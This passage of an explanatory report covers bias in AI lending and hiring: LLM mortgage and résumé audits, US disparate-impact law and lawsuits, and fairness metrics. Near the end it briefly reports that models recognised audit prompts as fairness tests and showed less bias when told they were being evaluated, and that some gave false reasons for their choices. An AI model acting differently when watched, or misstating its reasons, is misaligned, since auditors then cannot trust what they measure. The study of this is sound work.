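| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

A general request for unbiased, lawful decisions raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap to 6.8 points. Across 60 combinations of model, state and group, it also increased the number in which the model gave "other" as a reason significantly more often for minority areas, from 20 to 35. An instruction can therefore narrow the gap in decisions and still make the reasons worse, so a lender would need to check both.

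The experiment differs considerably from real lending. The models had between 7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The prompts included little financial information, with no credit score or savings, so the models may have given the neighbourhood more weight than they otherwise would. The prompt format differed from the one used in training, which may have weakened the anti-bias instructions in particular. Because real lenders had refused every application, the refusal rates do not represent ordinary applicants.

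The prompt also stated the percentage of minority residents. Agarwal and colleagues call this a proxy for race, but it is unusually direct, and a lender could remove it more easily than the clues in an address or a name. The study is good evidence that these four models react to a neighbourhood's racial make-up, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do so if the prompt did not mention it.

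According to figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite, 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, but that figure includes tasks such as sorting documents, so it does not mean that language models approve loans on their own. A more realistic test would give current commercial models a full application, including the credit score, and measure how their advice changes a human underwriter's decision.

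### The dispute over disparate impact in US lending law

A noisy credit score, or a language model whose output changes with the neighbourhood, can have discriminatory effects that no one intended. In the United States, whether the law covers such effects now depends on the type of loan and the state.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans credit discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age and national origin. Regulation B, the federal rule implementing the Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". Under this test, a policy with a disproportionate effect on a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful policy could not reasonably meet as well. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing the test, which took effect on 21 July.

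The Bureau's main reason is the wording of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes. According to KPMG (2026), the Bureau concluded that these words do not refer to the effects of an action. The change also follows an executive order of April 2025 that directed agencies to stop using disparate impact. America's Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* supports the rule on the grounds that it would reduce uncertainty for lenders, who might otherwise avoid new programmes intended to include more people.

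Opponents also rely on the wording of the Act. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), by the consumer law centre NCLC, argues that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted disparate impact. NCLC adds that the Court accepted disparate impact for housing in 2015, and that Congress amended the Act several times without rejecting it. Husch Blackwell (2026), a law firm, reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed.

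The effect on borrowers is uncertain. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the US government's audit office, summarises the Bureau's analysis. The Bureau expects lower costs for lenders and perhaps lower prices for some consumers, but accepts that others may face greater barriers to credit. It had no data to quantify lenders' savings.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and the two sides will submit written arguments until 12 January 2027. The court is therefore unlikely to decide the case before then, and lenders must follow the new rule in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the Court may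 well side with the Bureau.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC is one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs.

Intentional discrimination is still illegal under the rule, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that this includes the deliberate use of a neutral criterion as a proxy. Regulation B also still requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, so a lender that gave a model's unexplained "other" as its reason would risk breaking the law regardless of how the lawsuits end.

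Disparate impact also still applies to mortgages and other home loans, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but an agency cannot overturn the Court's reading of the Act. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, borrowers may have to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the Bureau's interpretation.

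Federal and state enforcement are diverging. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). That month the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

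Even the old effects test might have done little about noisy scores. A lender could argue that predicting default is a legitimate business need, and the challenger would then have to identify a less harmful method that works equally well. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that a different algorithm trained on the same files would rarely qualify. A stronger challenge would propose better data, such as rent records, and show that it narrows the gap without increasing losses. The case against the language models in the mortgage audit would be simpler, because a lender could remove the neighbourhood's racial make-up from the prompt without losing information about the applicant.

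## Hiring decisions by language models and screening software

Clues to race, sex or origin are harder to remove from résumés than from the mortgage prompts, because a school, language or past job can be both such a clue and evidence of skill. Bias can enter hiring software from an employer's past hiring decisions, or from the web text and post-training used to build a general language model.

### Past hires and web text

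Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example of software that learned from past hiring choices. According to Webster's *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2026), the company trained it on ten years of its own résumé data. The tool learned to use proxies for sex, marking down graduates of two all-women colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

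A general language model uses associations from its pretraining text, such as those between names and occupations, rather than an employer's records. Post-training may have weakened, hidden or reversed these associations. An employer who pays for access to the model usually cannot inspect either stage of training.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared Match Score, a screening product sold by their employer, Eightfold, with nine language models on about 10,000 real applications with the names removed. Match Score was better at predicting which candidates had succeeded, for example by getting an interview or an offer (AUROC 0.85, against 0.77 for the best language models). It also selected candidates of different races at nearly equal rates, while GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian candidates and 66% of Black candidates.

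Eightfold stands to gain from this result. The test also favors its product, because a model trained on hiring decisions should be good at predicting them, whether or not those decisions picked the best workers. The gaps in the language models' selections do not prove bias either, since the real candidates may have differed in relevant experience. A paired test avoids this problem by keeping the résumé the same.

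### The same résumé under two names

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports the largest such test of language models. The researchers wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name distinctively common among Black Americans and the other a name distinctively common among White Americans. Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, read one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview.

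GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave both candidates the same answer in 94.2% of pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the candidate with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The gap in acceptance rates is therefore:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%

A second test with 48,048 pairs compared men and women. The table gives the lead for White names and for men in percentage points. A minus sign means the model favoured Black names or women, and brackets mark results that could be due to chance after correcting for the number of models tested.

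| Model | Said yes to (race test) | Lead for White names | Lead for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | (−0.37) | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
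| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | (−0.40) | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | (−0.14) | (0.11) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | (−0.18) |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Seven of the 13 later models clearly favoured Black names, and none clearly favoured White names or men.

Gao and colleagues compare these gaps with a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Gao and colleagues put the human gap at 1.6 points in favour of White names among applications for the same kind of job at the same employer. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.1 points for the same experiment, which would make GPT-3.5-turbo about as biased as the human recruiters rather than more biased.

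The relative effect of a gap in percentage points also depends on the acceptance rate. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, a gap of about 3.2 points meant 50% more callbacks for White names, because employers called back so few people. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted nearly everyone, so its gap made White candidates only about 2% more likely to be accepted, but it made Black candidates about 25% more likely to be rejected.

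GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of profiles in Gao and colleagues' race test and 45% in their gender test, although they describe using the same prompt and building the profiles in the same way. They do not explain this 32-point difference, which is far larger than any gap by race or gender.

### Whether post-training reversed the bias

Gao and colleagues suggest that pretraining taught models to favour White names, that post-training overcorrected this, and that newer methods have brought models closer to neutral. They did not test this explanation, and their results support it only weakly.

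Only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so its results may not represent its generation. The later models are not steadily more neutral. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap, but GLM-5.1, the newest model, favoured Black names more than any other except Llama-3.1-8B. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B within four months of each other, but their race gaps were 3.01 and 0.16 points.

The paper also reports that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, which could happen if one change in training caused both preferences. But across the 13 models with both results, the correlation is only about 0.3, and it falls to roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo, so this argument also depends on that one old model.

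Besides the changes in post-training, models grew between 2023 and 2026, and developers collected newer text, which contains more discussion of biased hiring software. The names in the test came from published lists that researchers have used for years, so newer models may have learned to associate those names with discrimination studies, though this is also conjecture.

Researchers could test this explanation directly by giving the same résumés to a model before and after its post-training. Llama would be suitable because Meta publishes both versions. If the version without post-training favoured White names and the finished one favoured Black names, the explanation would be much stronger.

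Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect the same cause in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. When they had models choose between equally qualified candidates, most chose White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. But this team also tested only finished models. Post-training probably contributes to the newer pattern, since two teams found it with different methods, but neither measured how much.

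Limiting the models to one-word answers is another weakness. Suppose a name lowers a model's assessment of every candidate by 3 points out of 100, and the model answers yes for everyone above 50. The answer changes only for candidates just above the cut-off, so a test that records only yes or no will miss most of the effect. Gao and colleagues also prevented some models from reasoning before they answered, which an employer might not do.

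### Why other audits disagree

The same model can appear to favour women in one task and men in another. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini's acceptance rate was 1.85 points higher for women than for men. When Keita and colleagues asked the same model to estimate salaries, its estimates averaged $899 higher for men.

Keita and colleagues wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They gave these to five models, each acting once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the models assigned the male versions a higher average salary than the female versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

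The women's résumés also used words such as "empathetic" and the men's used words such as "decisive", because people often describe women and men in these ways. When the researchers used identical descriptions on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The wording therefore explains only part of the gap. It is also a realistic source of bias, because it would remain if an employer removed names.

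Both results can be right, because offering an interview and estimating a salary are different decisions. Together they count against the idea that post-training has simply made models prefer women. Post-training may have changed obvious decisions, such as accepting or rejecting a candidate, more than it changed less obvious ones.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that names had almost no effect on the decisions of five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, acceptance rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the true average gap was probably no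 more than half a percentage point. The hiring test used only 12 basic résumés, and an average over five models can hide a gap in one of them.

Their work also exposes a weakness in a common kind of audit, which gives a model copies of one résumé under different names. The models ranked four such copies as equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases, compared with 2% when the résumés differed in quality. But they also ranked the copies equal when only a hobby differed, so this kind of audit cannot reveal whether a model would favour one group among ordinary applicants.

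The details of the task can also create or widen a gap between groups. In research by Karvonen and Marks, cited by Keita and colleagues, instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context, and interview rates were up to 12 points higher for Black and female candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the job advertisement instead of the résumé. Across six open models, advertisements that stressed assertive qualities lowered women's scores. The effect came mainly from stating the candidate's group outright, so it may be weaker when only the name on a résumé suggests the group.

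An employer therefore can't rely on a model's good result in someone else's audit. The audit needs to use the employer's own prompt, job type and answer format.

### Caste, migrants and foreign qualifications

Most of these audits use American names, job advertisements and racial categories, but discrimination in hiring extends well beyond the United States. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found racial and ethnic discrimination in most places and little change over time.

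*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested whether caste affects how AI models score résumés in India. The researchers wrote 210 résumés for 14 Indian jobs in information technology, law, medicine, healthcare operations and education, and made 80 versions of each. Some versions had surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, and the rest had other surnames. Four open models scored them. On average, the type of surname had no significant effect on scores or shortlisting.

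Some individual differences were very large. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same résumé for an information technology job 55 out of 100 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave an orthopaedic surgeon 30 under a protected-group surname and 70 under another. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, and some differences favoured the protected group. Among thousands of comparisons, a few gaps this large could easily occur by chance. They are better evidence of unstable scores than of caste discrimination, though an applicant who loses 40 points by chance is still treated badly.

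Earlier results on caste, which Roy and colleagues summarise, are mixed. One study found that models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often. Another changed the names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect. Surnames are an imperfect sign of caste because people of different castes can share one. A model that does not respond to a surname might still respond to a stronger clue, such as a scholarship reserved for a protected group.

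There is less evidence about migrants. Field experiments that Keita and colleagues cite found that employers discriminate against Arab applicants and call back fewer people with experience abroad. Keita and colleagues included Arab names in their own test, but the differences between ethnic groups varied from model to model. None of the audits described here set out to test foreign degrees or foreign work experience.

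Screening software and language models could both disadvantage people with foreign qualifications. An employer that has rarely hired graduates of foreign universities has few records of how they perform, so software trained on its past choices may score them poorly. A language model has probably read much more about American universities than about equally good ones in Nigeria or Vietnam. Researchers could test for this bias by changing the country of a degree while keeping its subject and standard the same. They would have to choose the jobs carefully, because a nurse who trained abroad may need a local licence, while a programmer usually does not.

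American tests can also miss how a local requirement changes the result. When Castleman and colleagues tested a sales job for German speakers, the models' usual preference for Black and female candidates was weaker or reversed. Such requirements are common outside the United States, so gaps measured on ordinary American jobs may not apply there.

### Whether the models can judge competence

Equal treatment is a poor reason to use a screening tool that cannot tell good candidates from bad ones. To test whether models can tell them apart, Castleman and colleagues wrote pairs of résumés for real job advertisements. In each pair, one candidate met every listed requirement that the other met, plus one, two or three more. A model could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

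When the better candidate had three extra qualifications, most models chose correctly more than 95% of the time. When the difference was only one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-5 in 83% to 90%. Llama-3.3-70B did so in only 44% to 50%. Most mistakes were refusals to choose, which do less harm than picking the weaker candidate if a person then reviews the case. But many employers require a ranking, and a recruiter may see many candidates who differ by one qualification.

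Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average with real résumés from an online forum. The models' explanations for choosing between equal candidates also included false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

Roy and colleagues found that the form of the answer affects how well a model detects missing qualifications. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave a complete résumé an average score of 72 out of 100. The score fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications. With a yes-or-no answer, however, the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. Gao and colleagues' prompt may therefore have hidden differences in competence as well as bias.

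The score cut-off that best matched a model's own yes or no answers ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for two other models, so an employer who changed models and kept the old cut-off would get a very different shortlist. When models compared candidates directly, the order of the résumés affected their choices. All four models chose the stronger candidate more often when that candidate came second, and two chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for candidates listed first, so the direction of this effect depends on the model or the prompt.

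The way a résumé is presented can also change a model's decision. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote résumés in different styles without changing the evidence of skill. Llama-3.1-8B, the best of their small open models at identifying stronger candidates, reversed 29.6% of its decisions between pairs of candidates. This could harm groups who are less likely to know the expected style, such as recent migrants, but the study did not test that.

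Webster argues that a model can look fair because it fails to judge candidates at all. He tested eight chatbot services in mid-2025. For two of three jobs, the fast version of Grok gave nearly identical scores to people of every race and gender. But it also barely distinguished between three candidates for a human resources job, giving 92 out of 100 to one with the right experience, 92 to one from a call centre and 89 to a finance manager. ChatGPT's fast version gave them 83, 61 and 24 respectively.

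Grok was also easy to fool. It gave 15 to a service worker who applied to be a finance director, but 92 to a similar applicant whose résumé used finance terms in absurd ways, such as mentioning an overheard conversation about working capital. Grok would have passed a check for equal scores. The models in Webster's test are now old, and he submitted each of these résumés only three times, but newer models need to pass the same kind of test before anyone treats equal scores as a sign of fairness.

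All these tests measure whether a model follows the job advertisement. None measured how well candidates performed once hired, so a model could score high for accuracy even if the advertisement asked for the wrong qualifications.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US lawsuit over hiring software is against Workday, whose customers include many of the country's largest employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and was rejected every time.

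BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the plaintiffs also allege that the tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, disabled people and people over 40. They say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which would repeat past bias, as Amazon's tool did. Some rejections came within hours, and Mobley's résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have revealed his race. Workday denies wrongdoing and disputes the claim about training.

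The plaintiffs need evidence that the tools treated groups differently, because a long run of rejections does not prove discrimination. According to figures they cite, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about eight per 100 applications. The chances vary greatly between jobs and applicants.

So far the court has ruled only on which claims can go ahead, not on whether the tools discriminate. It rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the case to continue on the basis of disparate impact. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 it refused to dismiss further claims. *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reports that these include disability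 discrimination and breaches of California employment law.

The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes, which could include millions of people. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

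Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It says applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged contains no ages. Lenders that hold no data on race face the same obstacle.

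Workday adds that employers, not its software, decide whom to reject. That may matter legally, but a recommendation can still influence the employer's decision. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from language models changed the choices of people screening résumés. Webster cites another study in which about 60% of people failed to notice that a hiring algorithm was biased, even when the researchers prompted them to look.

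The audits of GPT, Claude and other general models are not evidence about Workday's tools. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer sets them up differently. A useful test would examine those features as employers used them.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to obtain a bias audit before they use automated tools that help decide whom to hire. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. As Webster points out, the law does not clearly require anyone to check whether the tool can recognise a suitable candidate, so a system that gave everyone a similar score could pass.

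Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but that an audit by the state comptroller in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. The law requires audits, but none of the research described here measured whether it has changed who gets hired.

Since 1 October 2026, according to Mills, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI. This gives them a reason to test their hiring tools even where no law requires an audit.

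## How unfair effects are measured and traced to data

New York City's hiring audits compare how often a tool selects people from each group. An auditor could also compare the tool's mistakes or the reliability of its scores across groups, and the same system often looks fair by one measure and unfair by another. Finding out whether a gap came from the training data requires different tests.

### Four measures of fairness

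Suppose a system flags people who may have an illness. Let D be 1 for people it flags, Y be 1 for people who are ill, S be the score behind the flag, and G be a person's group. The common measures are:

- selection rate: P(D = 1 | G)
- error rates: the false-positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G), and the false-negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G)
- predictive value: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G)
- calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G) = s for every score s

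A system passes the test for selection, errors or predictive value if the figures are the same in every group, and the test for calibration if the equation holds in every group.

In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 100 people in one group are ill, compared with 20 of the 100 in another. In both groups, the system flags 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
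| Ill | 50 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Healthy and flagged | 5 | 8 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Predictive value | 88.9% | 66.7% |

The error rates are equal for both groups, but one in nine of the people flagged in group A is flagged wrongly, compared with one in three in group B. The system also flags people in group B at 0.53 times the rate of group A.

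In US hiring, auditors often compare this selection ratio with 0.8, the "four-fifths rule". *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that this is a crude screen and not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. For example, a lender that approves 98% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.82, although it refuses the second group ten times as often, while an employer that hires 2% of one group and 1.5% of another fails with a ratio of 0.75.

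Calibration and predictive value are closely related but not the same. Suppose a calibrated system flags everyone who scores above 50%. If half the flagged people in one group score 60% and half score 90%, the predictive value for that group is 75%. If all the flagged people in another group score 60%, its predictive value is 60%.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the measures in one equation, where p is the base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates:

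FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate but different base rates, the equation gives them different false-positive rates. In the example, to reach a predictive value of 88.9% in group B while still catching 80% of ill people, the system could flag only 2 healthy people instead of 8. Its false-positive rate would then be 2.5% in group B, compared with 10% in group A. If the rate in group B stayed at 10%, even catching all 20 ill people would raise the predictive value to only 71.4%.

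The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates or if the system never flags a healthy person. In the second case, the system can still miss ill people, as long as it misses the same share in each group.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. Its three conditions are calibration in each group, the same average score for ill people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and they can hold approximately only if one of those cases is close to true.

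Both papers followed a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as higher risk. COMPAS's developer replied that the scores were equally reliable for both groups, and both sides had a point. Given rearrest rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, the published error rates imply that about 63% of Black and 59% of White defendants labelled higher risk were rearrested. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers on educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts by the 1970s.

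The size of the conflict depends on how accurate the system is. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that for any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole:

gap in scores + gap in calibration = mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it)

The gap in scores compares people in different groups who have the same outcome, and the gap in calibration compares those who have the same score. Both gaps are weighted averages. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome.

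In the example, 81% of all flagged people and 11% of all unflagged people are ill. Using those rates as scores gives a mean squared error of 0.115. Group A makes up 71% of the ill and 38% of the healthy, a difference of 0.33, so the right-hand side is 0.115 × 0.33 = 0.038. Because the error rates are equal, the whole 0.038 is a gap in calibration. Halving the mean squared error would halve the total. Elzayn and Goldin also cite experiments by Bell and colleagues in which models nearly satisfied several measures at once when small violations were allowed.

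Another way to avoid the conflict is to apply different measures to different outputs. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires the scores to be calibrated, but requires equal error rates only for the decisions based on them. This is mathematically possible, but when base rates differ between groups, the decisions will usually still have unequal predictive values.

Adding more measures does not settle whether a system is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another. Their proof does not show that the violated criterion matters morally, so people still have to decide which differences count.

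### Which measure should govern

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false-positive rates are not in themselves unfair. In a hypothetical caving trip that is unsafe for people over six feet tall, the organisers know only the length of each person's stride. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. Because men are taller on average, the organisers wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 men who would fit, but only 20 of the 100 women who would. To equalise these rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

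Likewise, in healthcare, if flagged patients receive extra care, equalising false-positive rates would usually require a higher cut-off for the group with more illness. Some of its members would then miss care that equally sick people in the other group received.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden considers 11 criteria and argues that only calibration might be necessary for fairness, and that a plainly fair algorithm can violate all the others even when base rates are equal. Coin flips show how error rates can differ between groups with equal base rates. Suppose half the coins in group A have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance, while in group B the chances are 60% and 40%. Half of all flips in each group come up heads. The best possible predictor, given each coin's exact chance of heads, wrongly predicts heads for 10% of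 the flips that land tails in group A and 40% of those in group B.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives calibration less weight in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that it concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. In her view, if the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, the data may be biased or the system may be compounding an earlier injustice. Hedden accepts that such gaps can be evidence of unfairness but does not accept that they are unfair in themselves.

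The coin example leaves out missing information, a common problem in lending and medicine. A lender could learn more about someone with a thin credit file, but nobody can know more about a coin flip than its chance of heads. Unequal error rates are therefore a good reason to examine the data, but equalizing them is a poor goal to impose on every system.

The best measure also depends on the decision. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to further checks, and equal false-positive rates for a decision to detain someone. A doctor who applies one cut-off to everyone needs a calibrated score.

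All of these measures miss harms that affect every group within one system. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) notes that employers use automated personality tests mainly for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres. Even if such a test has equal error rates by race and sex, people with low incomes bear most of the burden of taking it. Narayanan regards fairness measures as ways to diagnose a problem rather than targets to satisfy.

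### What a paired test can establish

A paired test doesn't need records of anyone's race or sex, because the tester assigns those traits. Its result applies only to the system, prompt and cases tested.

With yes-or-no decisions, only discordant pairs, in which the two versions get different answers, reveal which group the system favours. If b pairs favour one group and c favour the other, McNemar's test measures how surprising the imbalance would be if neither group had an advantage:

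(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo had 953 discordant pairs in one direction and 443 in the other. The result is 509² / 1,396, or about 186, whereas chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but each job advertisement appeared in four of them. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a likely range of 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points for the gap.

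Detecting a small gap requires a very large test. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap g when a share d of pairs is discordant, a tester needs roughly 7.85 × d / g² pairs. If 5.8% of pairs are discordant, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, a gap of 1 percentage point requires about 4,600 pairs and a gap of half a point about 18,000. An unpaired comparison would usually need more cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that pairing typically cut the required number by a factor of 2.15, though it compared the accuracy of models rather than their treatment of groups.

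Because of the noise floor, a count of changed answers also reveals little about the size of a gap. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, showed that:

expected share of changed answers = average noise floor + (gap)²

Suppose a model approves an applicant 60% of the time under one name and 50% under another. If it judges the application twice under the same name, its two answers will differ in 48% of pairs for the first name and 50% for the second, an average of 49%. If it judges the application once under each name, the answers will differ in 50% of pairs, so the 10-point gap in approvals raises the rate of disagreement by only one percentage point. Comparing which name is approved shows the full gap, because only the first name is approved in 30% of pairs and only the second in 20%. Even this comparison can miss effects that favour different groups in different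 cases and cancel out.

Names suggest more than a person's race. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested favoured popular names and names associated with women, older people and White people. A name can also suggest social class. If a tester swaps a name common in poor Black families for one common in rich White families, the tester cannot tell whether race or class caused a change in the result. The person with the name common in poor Black families loses out either way, but the evidence of racial bias is weaker. Testers can partly solve this by using names with different class associations within each racial group.

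Another test is to change the name but keep the group the same. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", for example, both names of Black women. It also changes a patient's stated gender while keeping the name. If swaps within a group change decisions as much as swaps between groups, the group is a poor explanation for those changes.

Models may also recognise a test, as they did when Vohra and Ravikiran gave them copies of one résumé. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all of them. That bias came from the models' own values, not from the demographic group of the person they were judging, and the notice may also have worked as an instruction to behave well. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites other work that found models' stated awareness of a test had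 little effect on their behaviour. How much this problem affects hiring or medical audits is unknown, but testers can reduce the risk by submitting realistic cases one at a time.

### Studying systems in use

Studies of deployed systems measure outcomes for real people, which a paired test cannot do. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) summarises research which found that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers in the United States paid interest rates 0.054 to 0.077 percentage points higher than White borrowers with comparable credit risk. On a $300,000 loan, that is about $160 to $230 a year.

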